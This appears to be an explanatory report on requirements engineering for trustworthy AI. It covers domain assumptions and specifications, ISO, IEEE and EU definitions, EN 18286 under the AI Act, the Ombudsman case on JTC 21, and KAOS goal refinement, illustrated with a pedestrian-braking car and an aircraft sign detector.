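# Turning trust and safety requirements into checkable software and hardware specifications

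## Requirements, specifications and learned components

Laws and policies call for artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be safe, robust or trustworthy, but the engineers who build those systems need narrower statements that they can check with a test or a proof. Requirements engineering connects the two by working out what people need from a system, stating it precisely, and tracing it to the parts that must deliver it. For example, engineers cannot test "the system shall be trustworthy" until it is broken down into specific requirements, such as "the detector shall miss at most 10% of signs in the test set".

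That sentence closely follows one in Pai's *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), written for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. It specifies a component, a quantity to measure, a limit, and the images on which to measure it. Two engineers who disagree about the detector can run it on the same images, count the misses and get the same number. They have no such procedure for checking whether it is "trustworthy". NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for the agency's engineers, lists "safe" and "robust" among the unverifiable terms to avoid in requirements, and includes a check on whether compliance can be measured.

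A detector could pass the test and still fail at an airport where the signs are dirtier or stand at another angle. Pai points out that engineers can only estimate the true error rate in use from test images, which have to be representative of what the camera will record. A 10% miss rate also seems high for a safety device. Whether it is acceptable depends on how the rest of the system combines several images of the same sign, and on how much harm a missed sign could do. Whoever approves the number therefore needs an argument that meeting it helps to make the whole system trustworthy.

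### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that a person holds towards someone or something. Trustworthiness is a property of the thing itself, which standards bodies define roughly as a system's ability to verifiably meet its stakeholders' expectations. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, found that philosophers and psychologists agree on this distinction. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), a review of research on language models in programming, reports that software engineers seldom observe it.

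People's trust in a system can differ from how trustworthy it is. A good advertising campaign, for example, raises trust in a car without changing its brakes. Psychologists who study automation use the term calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. People who trust a system too much misuse it, and those who trust it too little don't use it even when it is good. For this reason, Baltes and colleagues object to studies that measure trust in coding assistants by how often programmers accept the generated code. Many programmers use these tools despite doubting their accuracy.

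Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the term "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense. This objection is about whether "trust" is the right word for relying on a machine, which does not affect whether a detector finds the signs.

The attitude still matters to designers, because people's reliance on a system affects what happens when they use it. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) argues that an autonomous system must be safe and must also be seen as safe by the people around it. It adds that every technique for demonstrating trustworthiness, from testing to mathematical proof to monitoring a running system, starts from a specification to check the system against.

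### Requirement, specification and the assumptions between them

Engineers often use "requirement" and "specification" almost interchangeably. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave them separate meanings. A requirement describes what should be true in the world once the system is in use, and a specification describes what the system itself must do, in terms of what it can sense and control. Zave later summed up the message of their 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", by writing that the environment "is the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

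A lift example in Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) shows why requirements and specifications differ. Passengers want the car to come to their floor and stop there. The control computer cannot move the car or observe its position directly, but it can switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. Facts about the equipment connect these operations to what passengers want. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the computer switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If wear lets the car coast for 10 inches instead, it stops 1.75 inches too high and a passenger may trip, even though the software meets its specification.

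The general relation is:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for the domain assumptions, which are statements about the environment that hold whatever the system does. S is the specification and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so R is true in every situation where D and S are both true. Jackson, who writes E for the environment instead of D, insists that R must follow from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. An engineer who needs another fact to complete the reasoning has found a missing assumption and must write it down.

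Some requirements cannot be turned into a software specification, even when they are precise. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot distinguish one passenger from another, so no software could meet this requirement unless the customer changed the lift.

### A car at a pedestrian crossing

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply the relation to a car that brakes by itself at a crossing. A simplified version has these parts:

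- Requirement: the car hits nobody on the crossing.
- Specification: whenever the camera image shows a pedestrian within a set distance, the detector signals it; whenever the detector signals a pedestrian, the controller applies the brakes.
- Domain assumptions: anyone on the crossing is visible to the camera, and a car that brakes at the set distance stops in time.

When a woman steps onto the crossing, the image shows her because pedestrians are assumed to be visible. The detector and controller meet the specification, so the car brakes, and its stopping distance is short enough that it halts before reaching her. In thick fog, the image shows only grey, so the detector correctly signals nothing and the controller correctly leaves the brakes off. The car hits her even though it has met its specification.

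An aircraft's computerized braking system relied on a false assumption of this kind at Warsaw in 1993. A plane's weight normally compresses its landing gear when it lands, so the designers used that compression as the sign of a landing. A Lufthansa flight, warned of shifting winds, came in fast and touched down very lightly. According to RVS's *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the left landing gear leg did not compress enough for the computer to register that the plane was on the runway, and the spoilers and thrust reversers that slow the aircraft deployed about nine seconds late.

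Bennaceur and colleagues tested their car in a driving simulator, with a widely used image detector trained on general photographs. Over five runs with an adult and five with a child in moderate fog, the detector consistently missed the child and sometimes detected the adult late. It also failed on children in clear weather. They were in plain view but small in the image, and the detector's confidence stayed too low to trigger the brakes. In clear weather, the assumption about visibility held, but the detector did not meet the specification.

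The team's repairs show that it can be hard to tell a false assumption about the surroundings from a fault in the component. After the team retrained the detector on 1,000 labelled images of child pedestrians, the rate of successful braking in the same fog rose from 0% to 100%. "Pedestrians are visible" had looked like a statement about the weather, but its truth depended partly on what the detector had learned to pick out. These results come from small numbers of simulated runs, so they are weak evidence of how a real car would do on a foggy road. They do suggest that an assumption about a learned component's surroundings needs a measurable form, such as a minimum contrast or a maximum fog density, before anyone can tell whether the surroundings or the component was at fault.

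The relation also distinguishes three kinds of repair. Engineers can change the specification. In a separate trial, the team had the car brake gently at low detector confidence and fully at high confidence, which reduced collisions with children from every run to 2 in 25 without retraining. Engineers can also tighten the domain assumptions, for instance by ruling out driving in fog, or go back to the stakeholders and revise the requirement.

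### Verification and validation

Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks that the specification is what people needed. UC Irvine's teaching slides, which draw on a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, express verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* describes verification as proving that a product meets each "shall" statement, and validation as showing that it does its intended job in its intended environment.

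Verification establishes that the machine satisfies S. Validation has to check whether R is what the stakeholders want, whether D is true, and whether D and S together imply R. The braking logic at Warsaw could have passed every verification test its designers wrote, because tests derived from a specification share its assumptions. For the sign detector, counting misses on the test set is verification, while finding out whether pilots at a busy airport get their warning in time is validation. A larger test set of the same kind of image would not replace that validation.

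### What a learned component is

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the software and hardware that run it. Pai's sign detector is typical. Software first converts the camera's video into the form the model needs. The model, a neural network, then classifies each image as sign or no sign. Finally, ordinary code confirms a sign once enough answers in a run agree.

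The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Developers collect images and label each with the right answer. A training program runs an image through the function, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across the whole collection many times. The developers then freeze the weights and install the model, which from then on only computes an answer for each image it receives.

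Programmers never write down what a sign looks like. In Pai's notation, the model is a function f from possible inputs X to outputs Y, and a true function g gives the right answer for every input. A perfect model would have f(x) = g(x) for every x in X, but g is usually unknown. If engineers could write g out, they could program it directly and would have little reason to train a model. They have only a sample of its values, the labelled images.

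In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. This isn't possible with the weights of a neural network, so engineers have to specify a learned component by its outputs. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that, in practice, developers often specify machine learning by whatever score the training optimises, which is only loosely tied to what stakeholders need. A good score can also be misleading, as with the systems they cite for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which reached high accuracy by relying on irrelevant features of the images.

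Errors in a frozen model also differ from mechanical wear because the same input always gives the same output. A detector that misses an image today will miss the same image tomorrow. Engineers can still give the detector a probability of failure, because some inputs occur more often than others. Suppose it misses every sign in fog and none in clear air. Its miss rate will be 1% at an airport where 1% of images show fog, and the same detector's miss rate will be 20% where 20% of them do. A miss rate therefore means little without a description of where and under what conditions the component will operate.

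### The operational design domain

Engineers call that description the operational design domain. It sets out the conditions in which a system or component is meant to work. For automated driving, a draft United Nations (UN) regulation would require manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. For a single model, Pai uses the term for the description of the input space X and treats the frequency of different inputs as a key part of it.

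The operational design domain supplies much of D. The engineers intend the argument from specification to requirement to hold only within this domain, and promise nothing outside it. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that most automated driving systems under consideration for deployment depend on a carefully defined domain, since nobody could specify good driving for every road and circumstance.

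A manufacturer can abuse a boundary of this kind. If its car fails in fog, it can declare fog out of bounds and stop counting the failure without changing the car. Bennaceur and colleagues guard against this by separating failures under conditions the car could plausibly meet from failures in unrealistic scenarios, and they count moderate fog as plausible. Excluding fog fixes the problem only if something keeps the car off foggy roads, so the system also needs a requirement to detect that it is leaving its domain and respond safely.

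### From a policy word to a circuit

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules are not yet fully in place. A United Nations notice (2026) starts a six-month period that must pass before one of the texts, a draft regulation on vehicle approval, counts as adopted. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) describes the central principle as it stood in the January draft, which is that a driving system must be free from "unreasonable safety risk" and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Several levels of statement lie between that principle and the transistors in the car. The table sketches them for the car at the crossing, with invented figures.

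| Level | Example of a statement | How someone checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Law or policy | The system is free from unreasonable safety risk | An authority judges the manufacturer's evidence |
| System requirement | The car hits nobody on a crossing within its operational design domain | Simulation, track tests and road tests |
| Component requirement | The detector signals a pedestrian within half a second of the person coming into view | Tests on recorded and staged scenes |
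| Model | The trained model misses at most 10% of pedestrians in the test images | Counting |
| Code | The converted model on the car's computer answers within 20 milliseconds | Timing measurements and code analysis |
| Chip | Memory faults corrupt the stored weights less often than a stated rate | Fault injection and hardware monitoring |

The relation D, S ⊨ R applies at each step down, with the lower statement as S and the higher one as R. Jackson allows for this by treating "machine" and "environment" as relative terms, so that for the developers of an operating system's core, the rest of the same computer is environment. Similarly, the camera is environment for the people who train the pedestrian detector, and the code is environment for the chip's designers. Each group makes assumptions about what its neighbours deliver, and the argument for the top statement holds only if all of those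 assumptions do. For example, a model that meets its 10% limit on a developer's workstation may not meet it after conversion for the car's computer, and the argument for the higher statements would then depend on a figure that is no longer true.

The step from the law to the system requirement is different in kind because somebody has to decide what the law's words cover. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, manufacturers will have to bring evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. But test results can't show that a risk is "unreasonable" or that a driver is "careful" until those words have been defined. The same difficulty arises on a small scale in the UK Highway Code, under which a driver who has overtaken should move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. Abeywickrama and colleagues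 use this rule to show how much interpretation human drivers supply. A learner picks up the meaning of "cut in" from an instructor over many lessons, but an engineer has to choose a distance in metres.

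## How standards and law define trustworthiness

An engineer who needs such a distance can look to standards, which define trustworthiness and list its parts. The law may then require one of those parts, such as accuracy, and leave the details to further standards. The European Union (EU) AI Act shows how much this process can narrow the meaning of a term, and where it stops before setting a number.

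### The ISO definition and the lists of properties

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TR 24028, a technical report on trustworthiness in AI, in May 2020. It defines trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", according to arc42's *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020*, a reference page for software architects. A technical report of this kind provides vocabulary and background, so a manufacturer cannot comply with it or breach it.

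The definition doesn't specify whose expectations count. The ISO report lists developers, operators, users, regulators and affected people among the stakeholders, and notes that they expect different things. For example, a pilot wants a warning at every No Entry sign, while an airline also wants few false alarms, because crews learn to ignore a device that is often wrong. Because the definition also requires verifiability, an expectation that nobody can think of a way to test is either replaced with a testable substitute or dropped from the assessment.

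To make the definition usable, standards bodies divide trustworthiness into properties. arc42 lists 14 from the ISO report. The EU's expert group on AI, which included Metzinger, settled on seven requirements in 2019. P8000.1, a draft standard from the engineers' association IEEE, uses the same seven headings as principles to score. Its working group approved a first version of the draft in April 2026. The table's matches between the lists are approximate, since several ISO properties could go under more than one heading.

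| EU requirement and IEEE principle | Matching properties in the ISO report |
|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Reliability, robustness, safety, security, availability, resiliency, accuracy |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, integrity |
| Human agency and oversight | Controllability |
| Transparency | Transparency, explainability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness |
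| Accountability | Accountability |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None, though an annex surveys societal issues |

Six of the seven headings recur, so there is broad agreement on what trustworthiness includes. The lists differ mainly in how finely they divide the properties. Half of the ISO properties fall under "technical robustness and safety", and an engineer has to separate them again before testing. A detector that is accurate on clean images can still fail on dirty ones, and one that handles dirt well can still be easy for an attacker to fool.

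### Conflicts between properties, and the single score

Some of these properties conflict. To check whether a program that sorts job applications treats ethnic groups equally, its provider needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which privacy rules bar companies from collecting without good reason. Detailed explanations of a model's answers help the people it affects, but they can also help an attacker copy the model. In the car at the crossing, safety conflicts with availability. If the controller brakes whenever the detector reports even a slight chance of a pedestrian, the car hits fewer people but also makes unnecessary stops, such as for shadows.

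A single score hides how a developer has settled such conflicts. Suppose an assessor scores two systems from 0 to 1 on each of the seven principles. System A gets 0.9 on six of them and 0.2 on privacy. System B gets 0.8 on all seven. The average is 0.8 in both cases:

(6 × 0.9 + 0.2) / 7 = 0.8

A hospital that handles patient records would want to know whether it was buying A or B. Weighting privacy more heavily would give them different scores, but someone would have to decide how much privacy to trade for a gain in transparency, and testing the systems can't settle that. Using the lowest score instead of the average gives A 0.2 and B 0.8, but it also gives A the same score as a system that scores 0.2 on everything.

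The IEEE draft avoids the problem by giving seven separate scores, and its method is meant to account for dependencies between the principles. Assessors can also select criteria to suit regional norms, legal systems and cultural values. This makes the scores more relevant locally but harder to compare, because the same product could score differently in two countries. The working group also intends the method to support certification, which reduces the seven scores to a yes or a no. Whoever designs the certificate will therefore have to set a pass mark for each principle, or decide which failures a good score elsewhere can offset.

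### From a property to a measurement

In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a certification scheme that comes closer to specifying measurements. They developed it with the certification company CertX from 38 standards, guidelines and legal texts. For each property, the scheme sets objectives that an applicant should meet. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which are things the applicant does or documents to show that it has met the objective. Some concern processes or records, and others are technical methods that the applicant runs on the model.

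One of their two worked examples concerns performance. Applied to the aircraft sign detector, it gives this chain:

- Property: reliability.
- Objective: the applicant defines metrics for the system's performance and reliability.
- Means of compliance: the applicant picks suitable metrics for each main task, states the performance it expects on the training, validation and test data, and justifies its choice of metrics.
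- Measurement: the detector misses at most 10% of signs in the test set.

("Validation data" here has a narrower meaning than validation in requirements engineering. It refers to examples that developers set aside to compare versions of a model while they are still building it.)

The first three lines come from the scheme, but the 10% comes from Pai's aircraft example. The scheme requires applicants to choose a figure and defend their choice of metric, but it doesn't set the figure. A company that proposed a 30% miss rate, with suitable metrics and a careful justification, would meet this objective. The certifier could object only by going beyond the objective and considering how a missed sign affects the safety of the whole aircraft.

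In the second example, the applicant should document methods that satisfy the system's "specified AI explainability needs". For a linear regression model, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, one means of compliance is to name the inputs that mattered most. Forster and colleagues suggest picking the input whose coefficient has the largest absolute value, provided the inputs are on a common scale. Two engineers would always name the same input, so the check is as objective as counting missed signs. But it doesn't show whether the answer tells a person refused a loan what they needed to know. The method also doesn't work for a neural network, which has no single coefficient for each input.

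The current version of the scheme has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. These totals are a poor guide to how thoroughly it covers each property. Human oversight has 62 objectives, while safety has 2. Transparency has 29 objectives, as it did in an earlier version, but its means of compliance have fallen from 100 to 53. Fairness and data privacy have yet to be added, so a certificate based on the current version would leave out two of the properties common to all three lists.

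Forster and colleagues also evaluated 95 technical methods for measuring properties such as robustness and explainability. Researchers had built most of the available measurement software with little connection to regulation, and the team acknowledges that its suitability for showing compliance is "not entirely clear". A tool can produce a precise robustness score even if no one has shown that the score measures robustness in the sense the law intends.

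### "Appropriate" accuracy in the AI Act

The AI Act aims to foster trustworthy AI, according to the European Commission's web page *AI Act*. Apart from outright bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" uses, which include scoring exams, sorting CVs and assisting in surgery. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare each system's accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum.

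The legislators left the number out because a limit that suits exam scoring would be far too lax for a surgical robot, and accuracy means something different in each case. Since 1985 the EU has handled this problem in product law by putting only "essential requirements" in legislation and leaving technical detail to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

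The Commission first sends a standardisation request to one or more recognised European standards bodies. For the AI Act, it sent a request in 2023 and a revised version in 2025 to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The public can comment on a finished draft before the national members vote on it. The Commission then assesses the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

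Citation turns the document into a harmonised standard with legal effect. Authorities must then presume that a high-risk system conforming to it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, according to the recitals of the European Commission's revised request. A provider may prove compliance another way, but in practice following the standard can be the only way to do so, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the 2025 letter that prompted the Commission's reply.

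The European Commission assesses standards using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. The standard should also not include interpretations of the legal requirements.

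These criteria are hard to satisfy together when the law requires "appropriate" accuracy. A reproducible test needs a metric and a limit, and choosing the limit means interpreting "appropriate". If the committee leaves the limit to the provider, it avoids interpreting the law but allows the arbitrary choices that the checklist is meant to exclude. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

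### What EN 18286 requires

The first AI Act standard to complete the procedure was EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems, the procedures, records and responsibilities an organisation uses to control its work. The draft went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki, and CEN and CENELEC published the final standard in July 2026. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It announced the citation five days later, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported.

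EN 18286 sets out how AI providers in any sector should define, implement and maintain a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). BSI, the British standards body, relates the standard to Article 17 of the AI Act in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for matters such as design control, testing, data management, risk management and the reporting of serious incidents. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC, which took part in the drafting, says the standard translates legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify.

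EN 18286 is therefore a standard for management processes, and it sets no accuracy threshold for any product. A single threshold could hardly suit both exam software and surgical robots. An auditor can check that a company has a procedure for choosing an accuracy limit, that someone with the authority to do so approved the limit, and that the company ran the tests it had planned. A company can pass all of these checks even if the limit is a bad one. The presumption of compliance applies only to requirements that a standard covers, so a provider that follows EN 18286 gets no such presumption under Article 15 and still has to show that its system is accurate enough.

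The standard can still help with accuracy. A company that has to record who chose a limit, and on what evidence, is less likely to base that limit on whichever score the training program happened to optimise. Investigators can also examine the record after an accident.

The European Commission judged an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for Article 17 because its overall objective and its understanding of "risk" differ from the Act's. The standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, and many companies would have liked to reuse it. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include effects on the organisation's own plans. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company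 could manage risk in the ISO sense by insuring itself against lawsuits, without making its system any safer for people.

### The other standards and the amended dates

The Longterm Wiki reports that the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, datasets, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Only accuracy and robustness relate directly to a miss rate. EN 18286 was the first of the standards to appear in the Official Journal, so in mid-October 2026 no provider could yet rely on a harmonised standard for Article 15.

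The work had fallen well behind schedule. In February 2026, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. The same month, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported that preparation had sped up considerably since December. JTC 21 was also finishing a guide to how the standards fit together.

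The delay led the Commission to propose in late 2025 that the high-risk rules should apply only once standards and other support were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explained. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, then amended the Act. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before. High-risk systems built into products that already have their own safety laws have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

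If the standard on accuracy isn't ready by then, providers will have to argue for their own reading of "appropriate" without a presumption in their favour. The Act lets the European Commission write "common specifications" itself where standards are missing or deficient. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so. It preferred to consider guidance, but said it would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory.

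### A sector example from aviation

The AI Act affects the sign detector on an aircraft indirectly, through EU aviation law. Article 108 of the Act changes that law so that those who write aviation rules for AI must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in the aviation domains that Article 108 covers, within a framework that EASA could later extend to other domains.

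A notice of proposed amendment is a non-binding draft on which the agency invites comments. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. The July 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act also amended the aviation law to which Article 108 refers, so the final specifications will have to fit the amended text.

EASA can give "appropriate" a more definite meaning than JTC 21 can in a standard for every sector, because aviation already has shared ways of grading how bad a failure would be, and the agency had published guidance on developing learned components before the AI Act passed. EASA expects its proposal to maintain the current level of safety, which gives engineers an existing record to compare against, but they still have to work out what that level implies for a particular camera and neural network.

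### Who makes the choices

Some of the technical decisions that standards committees make are also decisions about what people owe each other. For example, a committee takes a position on fairness when it chooses whether to require overall accuracy or accuracy by group. Suppose a CV-sorting program judges 92% of men's applications correctly and 80% of women's. If five in six applicants are men, its overall accuracy is 90%. Under a standard that requires only overall accuracy, the provider could report the 90% without disclosing the gap. A standard that requires accuracy by group would expose the gap, and the committee would then have to decide how large a gap is tolerable.

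Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the public can't see who JTC 21's experts are. The committee publishes neither its minutes nor its experts' affiliations, and the group argued that large technology companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to impose rules like those for its own expert groups, including disclosure of interests and balanced membership. When she opened an inquiry, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho accepted that the standards involve not only technical choices but also "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect safety and fundamental rights.

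The legal status of the standards strengthens the complaint. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards "form part of EU law", even though private bodies write them, and that the public has an overriding interest in being able to read them. A 2016 judgment required the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. Yet the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), sent before the complaint, disclaimed responsibility for what the standards bodies produce and how they produce it. Anjinho found that hard to reconcile with the case law.

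In its longer reply of February 2026, the European Commission acknowledged that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting of standards. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote, and it decides whether to cite the finished standard. But the Commission said it may not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law's objectives. It also argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so the Court's ruling on public access doesn't apply to drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the standards they publish.

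That argument may be legally sound, but it doesn't answer most of the objection. The committee makes its choices before a standard becomes part of EU law, and the published text doesn't show which alternatives it rejected or who opposed them. The main safeguards that the Commission cites also come after those choices. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they see only the option the committee chose. The European Parliament and member states can object formally, but only after the standard has been cited.

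The European Commission pointed to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is some evidence against the claim that industry dominates the committee, but it is not decisive, because the Commission holds no official figures and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A head count also doesn't measure who has time to write drafts. The Commission acknowledged that the consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business organisations it funds still struggle with the cost and length of the process. These organisations can comment on drafts, but only the national standards bodies have a formal vote. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that 17 organisations have partner or liaison status in JTC 21.

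The Commission's best point is that JTC 21 needs companies' expertise. The Commission's expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them much of the knowledge of how to test one. This is a good reason to include companies, but it doesn't justify keeping their experts' affiliations private, since a committee can include people with an interest and publish what that interest is.

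CEN and CENELEC answered separately, in an annex to the European Commission's reply. Their rules restrict working documents to the bodies cooperating in the work. They stressed that for AI they had gone beyond their usual practice, with a public website, an online discussion group and the newsletter on inclusiveness, which had about 500 subscribers. These channels report on progress and help outsiders know when to comment, but they are a poor substitute for minutes when an outsider wants to know why a committee chose one metric over another.

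In April 2026, Anjinho wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring and its efforts at inclusiveness. She still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open. She pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards, not on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

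The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness about the choices JTC 21 makes. Where a standard sets only management processes, as EN 18286 does, the provider, not JTC 21, chooses the accuracy limit. The reasons for that choice are kept in the company's files, which regulators can demand to see but the public cannot.

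## Breaking a goal down into requirements

A company that has to choose an accuracy limit, and record why, needs a way to get from a broad goal to a statement about one component. Requirements engineers do this through refinement, replacing the goal with more concrete subgoals, and replacing those in turn, until each can be assigned to a single component or person. It is easier to draw the resulting tree of goals than to show that meeting the lowest-level subgoals would achieve the original goal, although this condition has an exact definition for goals with a clear test of success.

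### When a refinement is correct

Suppose a car has to stop within 3 seconds whenever a pedestrian steps onto the crossing ahead. An engineer might refine this goal as follows, with invented figures:

- Detection subgoal: the detector signals the pedestrian within 0.5 seconds.
- Braking subgoal: the controller applies the brakes fully within 0.1 seconds of the signal.
- Domain assumption: cars approach at up to 50 km/h, and at those speeds they stop within 2.4 seconds of full braking.

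The times add up to 3 seconds, so anyone who accepts these statements has to accept the goal. Axel van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, defines a correct refinement by three conditions. G is the parent goal, SG₁ to SGₙ are the subgoals, and Dom is the set of domain assumptions:

- Completeness: SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom ⊨ G
- Consistency: SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom ⊭ false
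- Minimality: if any one subgoal is left out, the rest and Dom ⊭ G

Completeness is the relation D, S ⊨ R applied to one step of the tree. If someone relaxes the detector's limit to 1 second, completeness fails, because a car can satisfy both subgoals and still stop half a second late. Engineers can search for such cases with a solver, a program that looks for a situation in which the subgoals and domain assumptions are true and the parent goal is false. Such a counterexample may suggest which subgoal is missing.

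Consistency fails if a designer, for the passengers' sake, adds a subgoal that the car never slows by more than 2 metres per second per second. Stopping from 50 km/h would then take about 7 seconds, so the subgoals contradict each other whenever the car meets a pedestrian at that speed. In logic, contradictory statements imply every statement, including the parent goal, so the faulty refinement would pass the completeness check even though nobody could build a car that satisfies it.

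A subgoal requiring the detector to also report whether the pedestrian is an adult or a child would violate minimality. The car stops in time without that information, so the company would be collecting labels and running tests unnecessarily unless another goal requires them.

Strictly applied, minimality would also rule out a backup radar, because the detection subgoal already requires a signal for every pedestrian. But no detector trained on data fully meets that subgoal. For such cases, van Lamsweerde gives a probabilistic version of the conditions, in which a subgoal belongs in the refinement if it makes the parent goal more likely to hold, as the radar does. The probabilistic version of completeness is very weak, because it requires only that the parent goal have some chance above zero of holding when the subgoals hold. Engineers still have to work out how large that chance is.

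### The KAOS method

KAOS, a method that van Lamsweerde and colleagues have developed since the early 1990s, uses these conditions to build a whole tree of goals. Bennaceur and colleagues apply it to their example of the car at the crossing.

The analyst first writes down a goal, here Achieve[SafePedestrianCrossing]. "Achieve" marks a condition the system should bring about, "Maintain" one it should preserve, and "Avoid" one it should prevent. The analyst then asks how the system could meet the goal. In an AND-refinement, the system has to meet every subgoal. Bennaceur and colleagues give the crossing goal two subgoals, that the car always detects a pedestrian who is crossing and that it always brakes when it detects one. They add the domain assumption that the pedestrian is visible.

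Neither subgoal has a time limit, so the sketch is incomplete by van Lamsweerde's definition. A car can detect a pedestrian, brake, and still hit her because it braked too late. The same gap later appeared in the team's simulations.

An OR-refinement records alternative ways to meet a goal, and people have to choose between them. For example, the crossing could instead use a sensor that sends a radio signal to approaching cars, and this alternative would need its own complete set of subgoals.

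The analyst stops refining a goal when one agent (a person, device or piece of software) can take it on. *Requirements Engineering*, by van Lamsweerde, explains that the agent has to be able to monitor whatever the goal depends on and control whatever the goal constrains. The detector can take on the detection subgoal because it receives the images and sets the signal, but it couldn't take on "the car stops" because it doesn't control the brakes. For a similar reason, Jackson's lift computer could not cancel an absent passenger's request.

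In KAOS, a "requirement" is a goal assigned to the new software, which is close to what Zave and Jackson call a specification. A goal assigned to anyone or anything else is an "expectation". For example, the garage may be expected to clean the camera at every service. An expectation differs from a fact about the world, such as a car's stopping distance, because people can negotiate it and may fail to meet it. An engineer who lists "the lens is clean" as a domain assumption may forget that somebody has to clean it.

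A finished tree links each component to the original goal through a chain of arguments. If a supplier asks to relax the detector's time limit, the engineers can follow the chain upwards to see which goals the change would affect.

### Obstacles

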